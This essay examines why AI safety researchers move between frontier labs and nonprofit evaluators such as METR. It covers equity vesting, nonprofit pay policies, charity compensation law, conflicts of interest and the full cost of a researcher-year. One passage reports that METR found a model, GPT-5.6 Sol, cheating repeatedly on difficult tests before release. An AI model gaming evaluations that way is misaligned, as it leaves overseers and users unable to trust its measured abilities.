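Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR. According to 金融界, her time there had convinced her that the industry needed a research group that could judge AI progress without commercial interests affecting the results. Geoffrey Irving worked on safety at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute.

Several more researchers left in the late summer of 2026, including Joe Benton, who resigned from Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition makes every frontier lab spend too little on safety. Benton thinks governments are unlikely to restrain the labs while outsiders can't see what happens inside them, and wants to show that independent checks are possible. The post does not mention pay.

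Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team at about the same time. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing 'immense harm'* (2026) reports that he thinks AI could cause such harm within five years. He and Benton were both moving into independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

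Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic that September and gave up his equity, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He told her that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners." By his own account, he left two months before any of his equity would have vested. If Ruth had quit her lab at the same point, she would have lost equity worth $330,000 at the first year-end price.

The size of Coxon's grant is not public, but Coxon left two months before the first part was due. Someone who merely preferred another job could have waited to collect it.

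### Separating pay from everything else

| Person | Move | Main reason given | Mention of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes | OpenAI to METR, 2022 | Independence from commercial interests | METR can raise enough money |
| Carlsmith | Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, 2025 | Influence on Claude's design | Equity could bias his judgment |
| Benton | Anthropic to METR, 2026 | Public scrutiny of labs | None |
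| Coxon | Left Anthropic, 2026 | Objection to the race | Gave up unvested equity |

A nonprofit director should ask why a candidate would stay at a lab, and which of those reasons the nonprofit could match. Access to models used to be almost entirely a lab advantage, but METR now has some too. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that it cheated repeatedly on difficult tests. In October, six METR staff got employee-like access at Anthropic. METR also accepts free computing from the labs, but not money. The labs give all this access voluntarily, and could withdraw it from an evaluator whose findings they disliked.

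Nonprofits have a harder time matching the labs' computing power for researchers who want to train large models or run thousands of experiments. Computing power matters much less to researchers who interview a lab's staff about their safeguards or check the reasoning in a risk report.

Good colleagues attract people to both kinds of employer. Carlsmith saw Anthropic's concentration of safety researchers as a benefit because he would have more colleagues who shared his focus. He joined even though he took seriously the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent, which could make people think alike and discourage them from criticizing the company.

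Labs and nonprofits offer researchers different kinds of influence. A lab researcher can change how the company trains its next model if her managers agree, while a researcher at METR can tell the public and lawmakers what that model does, including things the company might have preferred to keep quiet.

Freedom to speak is one of a nonprofit's main advantages. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tightened control over what staff could publish and post online from about 2022, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Researchers can sometimes negotiate, as Carlsmith did with Anthropic. They agreed that he would need approval to write about his work there but could otherwise write freely under his own name. He still expected social pressure and lack of time to limit his writing, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if they limited it too much. A less established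 researcher may not get such terms.

Conscience can give the same person reasons to leave a lab and reasons to stay. Benton describes former colleagues who are terrified of what they are building but fear that less careful people would replace them if they stopped. A nonprofit trying to hire one of them would do better to explain how the job could reduce the danger than to add $20,000 to the salary.

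### Who writes about leaving

These cases are a small and unusual sample. If 10% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees leave each year, that is about 530 people, and only a handful of them make the news.

People who leave on principle also have more reason to write about it. Suppose 100 researchers leave a lab, 20 because of its conduct and 80 for more money, a startup, family or a rest. If 50% of the first group and 5% of the second publicly explain why they left, readers would see ten statements about the lab's conduct and four about other reasons. They would conclude that 71% had left on principle, when the true share was 20%.

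Moves to labs are probably even less visible. A researcher who leaves a nonprofit because a lab tripled her pay gains little by announcing it. Carlsmith is an exception because he had written publicly about AI for years and wanted readers to know how far he endorsed his new employer.

Records from training programs such as MATS would be a better source, since the programs know everyone who completed them, including people who never write about their careers. The programs would need to record each person's employer every year, because a list of current employers doesn't show who has moved. For each job change, they would also need the best competing offer and the reasons for the choice. They would have to follow up with people who don't reply, since alumni who have left the field may be the least likely to answer.

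Records of moves between labs and nonprofits would have to separate the number of researchers who move from the chance that a given researcher moves. Suppose labs employ 1,000 safety researchers and nonprofits employ 300. In one year, 4% of the lab researchers move to nonprofits and 10% of the nonprofit researchers move to labs. The nonprofits gain 40 researchers and lose 30, even though their researchers are two and a half times as likely to switch.

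### How equity keeps people and frees them

Unvested equity gives a researcher a reason to stay at a lab, but vested equity makes it easier to leave once she can sell it, because someone with savings can live on a nonprofit salary. The table shows both amounts, before tax, for three invented employees. Lena has just joined Anthropic after the listing, Ruth has just had her first tender offer, and Omar has one year of his 2023 grant left. Anthropic's shares are valued at the $83 listing price.

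| Employee | Unvested equity, lost by leaving | Vested equity, kept |
|---|---|---|
| Lena | $400,000 | $0 |
| Ruth | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| Omar | $2.85 million | $8.55 million |

Lena loses her whole grant if she leaves, but she would have had to work four years for it, and another lab would probably offer a similar one. Her main difficulty is that she has no savings from equity to make up for a lower salary. Ruth's position is harder than it looks in the table, because the cash from her tender offer would not cover the cost of keeping her stock options.

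Omar has enough to retire on. If he paid 45% tax on his vested shares, he would have about $4.7 million. Spending 3% of that a year would give him $141,000, and adding FAR.AI's 2024 research scientist salary of about $136,000 would give him $277,000 a year to live on. But if he left now, he would lose about $1.6 million after tax from the last year of his grant. A nonprofit that cannot persuade him this year should ask again when the grant runs out in 2027.

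Labs also know when a researcher's equity grant will run out, and they can give valued staff a refresher grant, which is new equity that starts vesting before the old grant ends. A nonprofit should therefore ask a candidate about all of her grants, since a newer one may be what keeps her at the lab.

Owning shares can also affect what people are willing to say. Carlsmith worried that owning Anthropic stock might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company's business. He planned to keep his living costs low enough that he could afford to leave, or to see the stock fall. In LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, one reader thought it especially important for Carlsmith to refuse equity, because his independence might matter a lot one day. Another pointed out that a warning can be more credible from someone who would lose money if people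 acted on it, but thought having no stake was better for public statements.

Owning shares in a former employer is a more pressing problem for a researcher who moves to a nonprofit that evaluates that employer. An Anthropic researcher who joined METR in December 2026 could be helping to judge whether the company's models are safe while the lock-up still prevents her from selling her shares. METR would need to agree with her on a deadline for selling, and keep her off Anthropic's evaluations until she sells.

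### Departures after tender offers and the listing

If vested equity makes employees more willing to leave, departures should rise after employees get a chance to sell their shares. OpenAI's tender offers would be a good test, but there are no public figures on how many safety researchers left in the months after each one.

By early December 2026, Anthropic's shares had traded for only about two weeks, too short a time to see the effect of its listing. The lock-up treats former employees like current ones, so nobody has to stay to sell vested shares. Even so, a cautious researcher would want the cash before accepting a lower salary, particularly after the fall in the stock. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first trading day to closer to $1 trillion by November 28. Anyone whose RSUs have not met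 their service condition has another reason to wait. Any wave of departures would therefore probably come in 2027.

If researchers do leave Anthropic after selling their shares, money may not be the only cause. Three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks for AI companies, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remained committed to keeping safety at the center of its work. A researcher who sells her shares and then resigns over safety may have had those concerns for years but lacked the savings to leave.

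To test whether money from selling shares enabled people to leave, an analyst could use professional profiles to compare departures before and after each date on which shares became available for sale. Safety staff who had just joined would be a useful comparison group because they had nothing to sell. If they left at the same rate as colleagues with large vested holdings, the money probably didn't enable the departures.

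### Why nonprofits and auditors are short of people

According to 金融界, Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR could raise the money it needed but that a lack of people was holding it back. She would like to make the team several times larger. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited which questions the group could study, especially questions about how AI systems reason internally.

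Pay may still matter. METR's total pay is still well below the labs', and offering $1 million a year might attract some of the people it cannot find now. METR's president, Chris Painter, thought more lab employees might join, despite the lack of stock, once there was clear regulation of AI. That is plausible, because some people who doubt that a voluntary evaluator can change anything may be more willing to join one with legal authority.

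New laws would also increase the demand for evaluators. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) describes growing support for independent verification organizations, outside auditors that would check how well AI companies manage risk. In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to pass an auditing requirement, under which auditors check whether companies keep their own promises. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also have auditors judge whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough, though it is unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

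The Massachusetts legislature is considering a stricter bill that would require an annual compliance audit and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. If the bill covered five companies and each audit or assessment took six people two months, or one researcher-year, the five audits and fifteen assessments would take 20 researcher-years annually. If each company had two models that needed separate assessments, the total would be 35, the same as the number of people on METR's staff in August.

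Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas who teaches some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that very few people can answer the technical and governance questions that audits raise. Nat Purser, who works at a nonprofit that designs audit standards, called ongoing audits "a really intensive ask" but did not think the problem was insurmountable. Rep. Sara Jacobs is working on a bill that would have the government do some of the auditing while the new organizations recruit and train staff.

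If a strict law isn't phased in gradually like this, new auditors could end up hiring from METR and Redwood, which employ many of the people who already know how to do the work. The country would then have more auditors but fewer people developing the tests that auditors use.

### Whether safety researchers should leave the labs

The resignations of 2026 renewed the argument about whether people who fear advanced AI should work for the companies building it. Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of deep learning, published an open letter to lab researchers in October, with a headline urging those who prioritize safety to leave. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, especially access to information and resources. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to release.

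Bengio was also recruiting. He founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He told his readers that LawZero lacked time and "people like you." Like METR, LawZero appears to find it easier to raise money than to hire.

Carlsmith argues for working at a lab because only a lab can try out safety methods on the most advanced models, share credible evidence of danger and set an example for other companies. He thinks Anthropic probably makes the world better on balance, though he is less sure than he would like. He also thinks a job there can be worth taking even if the company does more harm than good, as long as the job itself helps. By the same reasoning, a researcher should refuse a job at a good company if her own work would mainly speed up dangerous AI.

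The blogger Scott Alexander objects to a more sweeping position than Bengio's. He calls it SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness." *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition, under which everyone at a frontier lab who takes the danger seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and their company behaves better than its rivals.

Alexander would prefer that companies and governments agree to pause together. His second choice, given in a later reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. But he thinks a general pause probably won't happen. If the race continues, he argues, humanity's chances depend heavily on whether the leading companies take safety seriously, which is less likely if everyone there who cares about safety has resigned.

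Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point but doubts that it applies to individual decisions. The labs would become more dangerous in a continuing race if every safety researcher quit, but if only a few quit, the labs lose little and the public learns something. There is some evidence for the last point, since Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world and prompted Benton to explain his own departure sooner than planned.

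In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin makes a moral objection. He thinks people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Staff at any lab can persuade themselves that they are the responsible ones and must stay ahead of someone worse, and if they all act on that belief, the result is a race. This is a good reason to distrust the argument when one's own employer makes it, but it may still be true in some cases, since some companies may really be more careful than others.

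In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes an option between racing and shutting down, in which a single lab stops work on making its models more capable and resumes if its rivals do not follow. During the pause, the lab would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. Its safety team would grow, so people who support a pause would have a reason to stay and press for one from within.

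For a researcher deciding where to work, the shortage of staff at nonprofits may matter more than the debate over what companies should do. Suppose a lab would replace her with someone 80% as good at safety research, while the post at METR would otherwise stay empty. If she moves, the lab loses a fifth of her output and METR gains everything she produces there. She should move if she would be more than 20% as productive at METR as at the lab, which is likely even with less computing power. The case for moving may be weaker if her replacement would be much less willing to object to a dangerous release.

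Senior researchers have an especially strong case for taking nonprofit or government posts. If one experienced person can supervise three capable juniors whom an institute would otherwise turn away, the institute gains four researchers. A lab would lose less, because it already has many people who can lead a team. The main exceptions are the few researchers whose advice determines whether a model is released, because no outside post gives them the same authority over that decision.

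## Setting pay at a safety nonprofit

Ruth's colleagues will compare her salary with their own, and the charity's tax return may make it public. A director can settle the general rules for pay more easily before having a particular candidate to please.

### Choosing a comparison group

The director first has to decide which employers to compare pay with. FAR.AI uses similar nonprofits, and METR uses the top labs. The right comparison can vary by role, since someone who runs evaluations of frontier models might otherwise work at OpenAI, while the bookkeeper might otherwise work at a museum. The best guide is a record of where people went after they resigned or declined an offer. If eight of the last ten went to universities or other nonprofits, the organization mainly has to compete with salaries there.

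Company pay can also serve as a ceiling on nonprofit pay. *How we approach charity staff pay and benefits* explains the salary formula of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate a significant part of their income. One donor replied that a charity should never pay more than a company would for the same work, because the employee then becomes one of its beneficiaries. Another was happy to fund "obscene bonuses" if they got results. This disagreement hardly affects researchers, since a lab would pay Ruth more than any safety nonprofit does. It matters for junior and support staff, because a formula that keeps the gap between junior and senior salaries small can raise their pay above what a company would offer. Giving What We Can answered that nearly all its staff could earn more at a company.

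The same discussion covered whether pay should vary by location. Paying more in expensive cities subsidizes people who choose to live there, but uniform pay rules out candidates tied to San Francisco by a mortgage, a spouse's job and children at school. One commenter suggested adjusting salaries for half the difference in living costs. That compromise suits remote jobs, but a nonprofit that requires people to work in Berkeley, as METR does for most technical staff, should pay the full Berkeley rate.

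### Four pay policies

The next table applies four policies to Ruth and to Nora, a hypothetical operations manager. Nora could get a base salary of $200,000 and total compensation of $280,000 at Ruth's lab, or $140,000 at an ordinary employer. Both live alone and could live modestly on $110,000 before tax.

| Policy | Ruth | Nora |
|---|---|---|
| Match the lab's base salary | $350,000 | $200,000 |
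| Pay 70% of the lab's total compensation | $374,500 | $196,000 |
| Pay what each person needs | $110,000 | $110,000 |
| Match the lab's base salary for scarce roles only | $350,000 | $140,000 |

METR comes closest to the first policy. Its staff list now includes Josh Engels, who left Google DeepMind in 2026, though pay may have had nothing to do with his move. Matching base salaries lets a researcher leave a lab without cutting her monthly budget, but it doesn't make up for lost equity. If the nonprofit applies the policy to everyone, it also pays Nora $60,000 more than it needs to. And if the labs raise base pay by 10%, the nonprofit has to find the money or abandon the policy.

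In 2021, Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, announced that it would set salaries at a fixed 30% below industry pay, starting at $150,000. It reasoned that employees who want the work to succeed for its own sake get part of the benefit, so they can fairly bear part of the cost. Critics replied that this means paying people less the more they share the organization's values, which rewards candidates for hiding their enthusiasm. A uniform cut mostly avoids that problem, because keen and reluctant candidates take the same percentage.

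A nonprofit that sets pay as a fraction of lab pay has to specify whether it means base salary or total compensation. Seventy percent of Ruth's base salary is $245,000, while 70% of her total compensation is more than her entire base salary at the lab. Using total compensation also ties the nonprofit's budget to the lab's share price. In the third year of Ruth's grant, when her total reached $1,015,000, the nonprofit would have owed her $710,500. It is also difficult to set pay for candidates without a competing offer. If the nonprofit asks them to get one as evidence of their market value, some will accept the other job. Lightcone was comfortable with that, and had encouraged its own staff to take other options seriously.

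AIM, a charity formerly called Charity Entrepreneurship that helps people start new charities, sets salaries by need. Until 2026, all its staff earned roughly £42,000 to £55,000. Its new range for London is £40,000 to £90,000 (about $54,000 to $122,000). Employees work through a budget that AIM never sees, then name a salary and the main circumstances behind it, such as children, poor health or debt. AIM doesn't negotiate or judge whether a need is valid, and it ignores seniority, performance and market rates.

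AIM's average salary rose by only about £10,000, and requests came in well below the ceiling, although outsiders had warned that everyone would ask for the maximum. AIM points out that its existing staff are a poor test, since people with higher needs were less likely to join or stay under the old policy. They are an even worse test for a safety nonprofit, because the top of AIM's range would be a 76% cut from what the lab's offer is worth to Ruth, and few people with an offer like hers would accept that cut.

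Pay by need also raises legal problems. AIM had lawyers review its policy because it was unusual. In California, an employer that pays a man and a woman differently for substantially similar work has to justify the gap with job-related reasons, which don't include having more children.

The UK AI Security Institute's technical allowance is a version of the fourth policy, because it raises pay for the technical staff whom labs are trying to hire without raising the whole civil service scale. The policy risks causing resentment, since Ruth would earn two and a half times as much as Nora, whose absence might stop everyone's work. Managers will also be tempted to classify every vacancy as scarce, which a director can limit by requiring evidence, such as two failed searches or several candidates lost to labs. With that safeguard, the policy is probably the best starting point for a nonprofit that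 needs lab-quality researchers, provided the nonprofit pays everyone else a fair market rate.

### The argument over high pay

Under its old policy, AIM's pay was low enough that it lost its preferred candidate over about £5,000 a year at least three times in 18 months. In its April 2026 survey, 35% of staff said they would be at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary didn't change. That is seven or eight people out of just over 20, and some of them would have stayed anyway. An extra £5,000 matters much more to someone on AIM's old median salary of £49,000 than to someone earning METR's midpoint of $394,000.

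*Considerations on Compensation* argues that an engineer who leaves industry can lose more in later earnings than from the initial pay cut, because returning gets harder with time. If Ruth spent three years at METR's midpoint salary, she would give up $366,000. If she then returned to a lab and earned 10% less than she otherwise would have for ten years, she would lose another $516,000. Safety researchers may lose less than most engineers, since labs hire from safety nonprofits and a public research record may raise Ruth's later pay.

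Fairness is another reason to pay more. In AIM's survey, 47% of staff relied on a partner, family or friends to make their finances work, and 88% were saving less than they wanted. Low pay therefore favors candidates with family money over those who support a family. A nonprofit could help staff who support a family more cheaply through benefits than by raising everyone's salary. METR, for example, offers 21 weeks of parental leave and covers some fertility care, though such benefits don't cover housing costs in Berkeley.

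Supporters of restraint reply that low pay selects for commitment. AIM used to think so, but concluded that it also selects for people who can afford to take low pay. Experiments in other fields have had mixed results. In Mexico, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) advertised government jobs at different salaries, and the higher salary attracted applicants who were more able and no less motivated by public service. In Uganda, Deserranno (2019) found that advertising higher earnings for community health work discouraged the most socially motivated applicants, who tended to stay longer and perform better.

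Neither experiment involved salaries like METR's. But a researcher with Ruth's offer would lose money by going to METR, so METR's pay still deters people who care only about money. This deterrent is weaker for candidates who couldn't get a lab job, so METR has to rely on interviews, references and trial work to screen them.

High salaries can also make donors trust a charity less, particularly since the highest ones appear in public tax filings without explanation. Barnes says METR can raise the money it needs, which suggests that large donors will accept high salaries. A nonprofit that depends on small donors may have less freedom to offer them. It can reduce the risk of losing donors' trust by publishing its pay policy before a journalist finds the salaries.

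The most serious objection to high pay is that charities may bid against one another. Researchers do move within the field. METR's technical staff, for example, include Ryan Greenblatt, formerly of Redwood Research, and Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Coefficient Giving. If a nonprofit fills ten posts by raising pay and eight of the recruits come from other safety nonprofits, the field gains two researchers. The other nonprofits may then have to raise pay to keep their remaining staff. The eight moves could still be worthwhile if the new employer makes better use of the researchers, or if some of them would otherwise have gone to labs. A director should ask every recruit where they would have worked instead, and share the totals with donors.

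### Setting bands and allowing exceptions

Once the director has chosen a policy, each role needs a salary band. METR's advertised range for technical staff is so wide that two people with the same title could have salaries that differ by $217,568. Narrower bands give managers less room for favoritism. For example, a nonprofit could pay researchers $220,000 to $280,000, senior researchers $280,000 to $350,000 and team leads $350,000 to $420,000. The nonprofit should write down what each level requires and assign each candidate a level before discussing money, so that good negotiators aren't placed above better researchers.

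Suppose Ruth qualifies as a senior researcher but won't come for less than $400,000. The director could justify that salary by making her a team lead, but this would give her a job she may not want and mislead her colleagues about what the title means. The director could instead offer $350,000 plus a $50,000 supplement for a scarce skill, fixed for two years. Anyone else at the nonprofit with the same skill should also get the supplement. If the director would be embarrassed to explain it to them, that is a good reason not to offer it and to look for another candidate.

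Spending on recruitment may be more effective than raising salaries. METR offered a $21,000 referral bonus in its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting. An employer pays a bonus like that once, while a $21,000 raise recurs every year and usually leads to raises for others in the same pay band.

### What US law requires

US law sets no fixed limit on charity salaries, but it penalizes unreasonably high pay for people with substantial influence over the organization, usually directors, senior executives and their close relatives. Anyone overpaid under these rules must return the excess and pay a tax of 25% of it, rising to 200% if they don't return it in time. Managers who knowingly approved the payment can owe 10% of the excess, up to $20,000. These rules usually don't cover ordinary researchers, though the wider ban on using a charity for private gain still applies.

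Under Treasury regulations, pay is presumed reasonable if the board follows a set procedure. Directors with no personal interest in the decision must approve the pay in advance, using suitable data on what comparable employers pay. They must then record the terms, the data, who was present, how they voted and their reasons by the next meeting or within 60 days, whichever is later. To overturn the presumption, the IRS needs evidence that the comparison was poor. A charity with annual receipts under $1 million needs data from only three comparable employers in similar places.

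Company salaries count as comparisons because the regulations base reasonable pay on what similar organizations, taxable or tax-exempt, would pay for similar work in similar circumstances. An alignment researcher at Anthropic does work much like a METR researcher's, so that comparison is easy to defend. A comparison between chief executives is much harder to defend, because running a charity with 35 employees is a different job from running a company with 5,300. A board that wants to count equity should use the value of new equity grants, not the current value of an old grant like Omar's.

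A charity also owes an excise tax on any pay above $1 million a year, at the corporate rate, currently 21%, according to Ropes & Gray's *IRS Announces Intent to Issue Regulations on Expanded Executive Compensation Excise Tax* (2026). A charity that paid Ilya Sutskever's 2016 salary of $1.9 million today would owe $189,000. Pay from related organizations counts toward the $1 million (Goodwin, 2025), so a charity cannot avoid the tax by splitting a salary with its own subsidiary.

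A July 2025 law widened this tax. It had covered a charity's five highest-paid employees and anyone who had been among them in any year since 2017. For tax years beginning after 2025, it covers every employee, according to the IRS's *Notice of Intent to Issue Regulations Under Section 4960* (2026). It still doesn't cover people who left before then, unless they had once been among the top five. The IRS plans to keep exceptions for some people who are paid by a related company and do limited work for the charity.

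The change makes little difference to most safety nonprofits, because anyone likely to earn over $1 million was already among the five highest paid. It would matter to a large nonprofit that decided to match labs' total compensation. If it paid ten people salaries of $1.28 million each, it would owe $588,000 a year in tax, twice what it would owe if only five of them counted.

### UK practice and annual review

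British charities face no equivalent excise tax. Their trustees, who are usually unpaid, must show that salaries serve the charity's purpose, and larger charities must report how many employees earn over £60,000, in bands of £10,000. *Our approach to pay*, by NPC, a London think tank for charities, describes a typical division of responsibility. The board sets the chief executive's salary, the chief executive sets the leadership team's, and that team sets everyone else's with help from a personnel consultant.

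NPC reviews pay at least once a year. AIM does so every April and whenever someone's circumstances change, so employees don't have to raise the subject themselves. A safety nonprofit's review should cover declined offers, resignations, pay gaps between people in the same role, and whether each scarce-skill supplement is still needed. A fall in Anthropic's share price would be a poor reason to cut anyone's salary, but it might allow the director to offer the next recruit a smaller supplement.

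### Substitutes for equity

A charity can use deferred cash to retain researchers, as labs use equity. It might promise a researcher $50,000 at the end of each year she stays, or $200,000 after four years. Neither promise can multiply in value the way shares can, and both depend on the charity still having the money. Donors should therefore provide the money at the start, and the charity should set it aside.

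Large deferred payments create tax problems. Under US rules for charities, an employee generally owes income tax on deferred pay when it vests, even if the employer pays it later. The pay also counts toward the $1 million threshold that year. If a researcher on a $400,000 salary had $800,000 in deferred pay that all vested after four years, her pay for that year would be $1.2 million and the charity would owe $42,000 in tax. It would owe nothing if $200,000 vested each year. The National Law Review advises charities to check their deferred pay plans for this reason.

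Retirement contributions avoid most of these difficulties, but they are small by lab standards. In 2026, a US employer can add up to $47,500 to the 401(k) of an employee under 50 who contributes the maximum, subject to tests that stop plans from favoring the highest-paid employees. METR's match is at most about half of that amount. Charities can also offer senior staff a second plan, a 457(b), with its own $24,500 limit. If the charity fails, its creditors can claim the money in that plan.

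Sabbaticals and secondments work better for people who want something other than money. Three months of paid leave after four years would cost about $98,500 in salary at METR's midpoint. A secondment, in which the nonprofit lends a researcher to another employer, could give her six months of access to a lab's computing or a government's classified information. Some US research nonprofits can lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years at a time under an exchange program. A lab might hire the researcher it borrows, so a secondment there should go to someone the nonprofit would be willing to lose.

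A safety organization that wants to offer equity can organize as a for-profit company. Goodfire, an interpretability startup, is a public benefit corporation, so it can give staff shares. Anthropic was one of its early investors. But such a company's most likely customers include the labs, and if it evaluates those labs, its employees could own shares whose value depends on satisfying them.

Selling services to labs creates some of the same pressure, even without shares. FAR.AI limits income from for-profit AI developers to 10% of its revenue, according to its policy page, *We are committed to transparency*. Based on its 2024 income, that limit would have been about $2.4 million. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, usually charges companies a fair market price but refuses payments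 that depend on its findings. It also refuses grants and investments from companies it evaluates.

### When evaluators own lab shares

Omar has $8.55 million in vested Anthropic shares. If he joined an evaluator and worked on a report that cut the share price by 5%, he would lose $427,500, more than a year's salary at METR's midpoint. He may be honest and still give Anthropic the benefit of the doubt in a close case. If he were harsh on OpenAI, readers could also reasonably wonder whether he was helping its main rival.

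A private lab can prevent former employees from solving this problem by selling their shares. Barnes kept OpenAI shares after leaving because the company offered only occasional chances to sell. It also refused to let her donate them, put them in a donor-advised fund or give them to another employee. In September 2021 she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity she had. Such a pledge removes most of the personal gain, but the donor may still care how much her chosen charities receive.

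Evaluators have adopted several rules on conflicts of interest. Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on that company's evaluation. METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose any that remain in its reports on companies. Disclosure is less disruptive than exclusion, but readers must guess how much the conflict affected the findings. Exclusion can leave small teams without the researchers they need. If eight of an evaluator's 20 researchers owned Anthropic shares, only 12 could examine Anthropic, and they might not include the people who knew its systems best.

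Funders have the same problem, since a grantmaker who owns shares in a lab may be deciding which of its critics to fund. Coefficient Giving requires its grant investigators to update a list of their interests at least once a year. Its lawyers can then recommend disclosing a conflict, adding an independent reviewer or taking the investigator off the grant. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it also barred staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but its rules on personal investments did not cover index funds. That exemption is sensible, because someone with $500,000 in an index fund that was 2% Anthropic would have only $10,000 in the company.

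Outside auditors may soon face formal standards for independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* lists equity stakes and bonuses linked to an AI company's results among the threats to assessors' independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and for cooling-off periods when people move between the industry and auditing, in either direction. The European Union's AI Office has begun collecting expert advice on independence requirements for external evaluators, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026).

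Cooling-off periods would address conflicts of interest that selling shares cannot. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI next year has a reason to go easy on it even if she owns none of its stock. But many of the best evaluators come from labs. If a recruit from Anthropic had to wait a year before examining Anthropic, her new employer would have to find other work for her while her inside knowledge went out of date.

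Until formal rules on lab equity exist, a safety nonprofit should set its terms in the offer letter. The letter can require a new employee to disclose all her lab equity, including unvested grants and pledged shares, and set a deadline for selling it. Until she has sold, she should stay off evaluations of the lab and its direct competitors. The nonprofit should explain these terms before candidates accept, because a forced sale might cost some of them more than the salary cut.

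## Working out the cost of a researcher-year

If a nonprofit hires Ruth at $394,000, the midpoint of METR's salary range, employing her will cost far more than that. A donor who divides a gift by her salary will overestimate how many years of her work the gift can fund.

### The formula

The full cost of a researcher-year, C, is

C = w(1 + t) + k + h + r/n

where w is the salary, t is payroll taxes and benefits as a share of salary, k is computing and AI tools, and h is overhead, such as the office, managers and operations staff. The last term spreads r, the one-time cost of recruiting the researcher, over n, the number of years the employer expects her to stay.

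In 2026, a US employer pays Social Security tax of 6.2% on the first $184,500 of salary and Medicare tax of 1.45% on all of it, which comes to about $17,000 for Ruth. A retirement match like METR's adds $24,500. Health insurance and the other benefits METR advertises, which include two catered meals a day and money for therapy, training and commuting, might cost another $37,500. The total is $79,000, or 20% of her salary.

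Ruth's AI tools could cost $26,000 a year, based on a software developer's calculation in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that 30 days of moderately heavy use in 2026 would have cost $2,180 at list prices. Adding $24,000 for experiments, which is a guess, brings the total for computing to $50,000.

METR's staff list is a useful guide to overhead. It names 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, or 0.28 operations staff per researcher. If each operations employee costs $200,000 with benefits, that is $56,000 per researcher. Office space might add $24,000. A tenth of a manager's time adds $47,000 if the manager earns as much as Ruth, for a total of $127,000. Recruiting Ruth might cost $60,000, including a referral bonus like METR's, trial work and staff time for interviews. If she stays three years, that is $20,000 a year.

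A nonprofit in London could hire a senior researcher for £145,000 ($196,000), the top of the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 range. British employers pay national insurance, a payroll tax, at 15% of salary above £5,000, so the nonprofit would owe £21,000. An 8% pension contribution and some health insurance would bring taxes and benefits to 25% of salary. Computing costs the same as in Berkeley, while offices, other staff and recruitment cost less.

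The postdoc earns the National Institutes of Health's 2024 minimum of about $61,000, and benefits add an assumed 25%. Universities also charge grants for buildings and administration, and a fairly typical rate on federal grants is 55% of direct costs. The overhead figure includes that charge and the cost of a tenth of a full professor's time for the year.

| | Berkeley nonprofit | London nonprofit | University postdoc |
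|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | $394,000 | $196,000 | $61,000 |
| Taxes and benefits | $79,000 | $49,000 | $15,000 |
| Computing and AI tools | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Overhead | $127,000 | $70,000 | $94,000 |
| Recruitment, per year of stay | $20,000 | $10,000 | $3,000 |
| **Full cost** | **$670,000** | **$375,000** | **$223,000** |
| Full cost as a multiple of salary | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |

Ruth's salary is more than six times the postdoc's, but her full cost is only three times as high, because an experiment costs the same whoever runs it. If she does three times as much useful research as the postdoc, she is worth the money.

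A donor may pay less than the full cost, because many foundations pay universities only 10% to 15% for overhead. At 15%, the postdoc would cost the foundation about $145,000, and the university would have to cover the other $78,000.

The 20% rate for taxes and benefits applies to Ruth's whole salary and is much too high for a raise. She already earns more than the Social Security limit and gets the largest possible retirement match, so a $50,000 raise would cost her employer only $50,725, including $725 in Medicare tax. In London, a £10,000 raise would cost about £12,300, because the employer pays national insurance and pension contributions on all of it.

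### Checking the formula against real budgets

METR spent $8.23 million in 2024, according to ProPublica. About half went to salaries, with $1.12 million for executives and $2.96 million for everyone else. METR has grown since then, so dividing the total by its present staff would give too low a figure. Its listed technical staff earned a median of about $227,000 in 2024, and $2.96 million would pay 13 people at that rate. If all 13 were researchers, METR spent about $631,000 per researcher.

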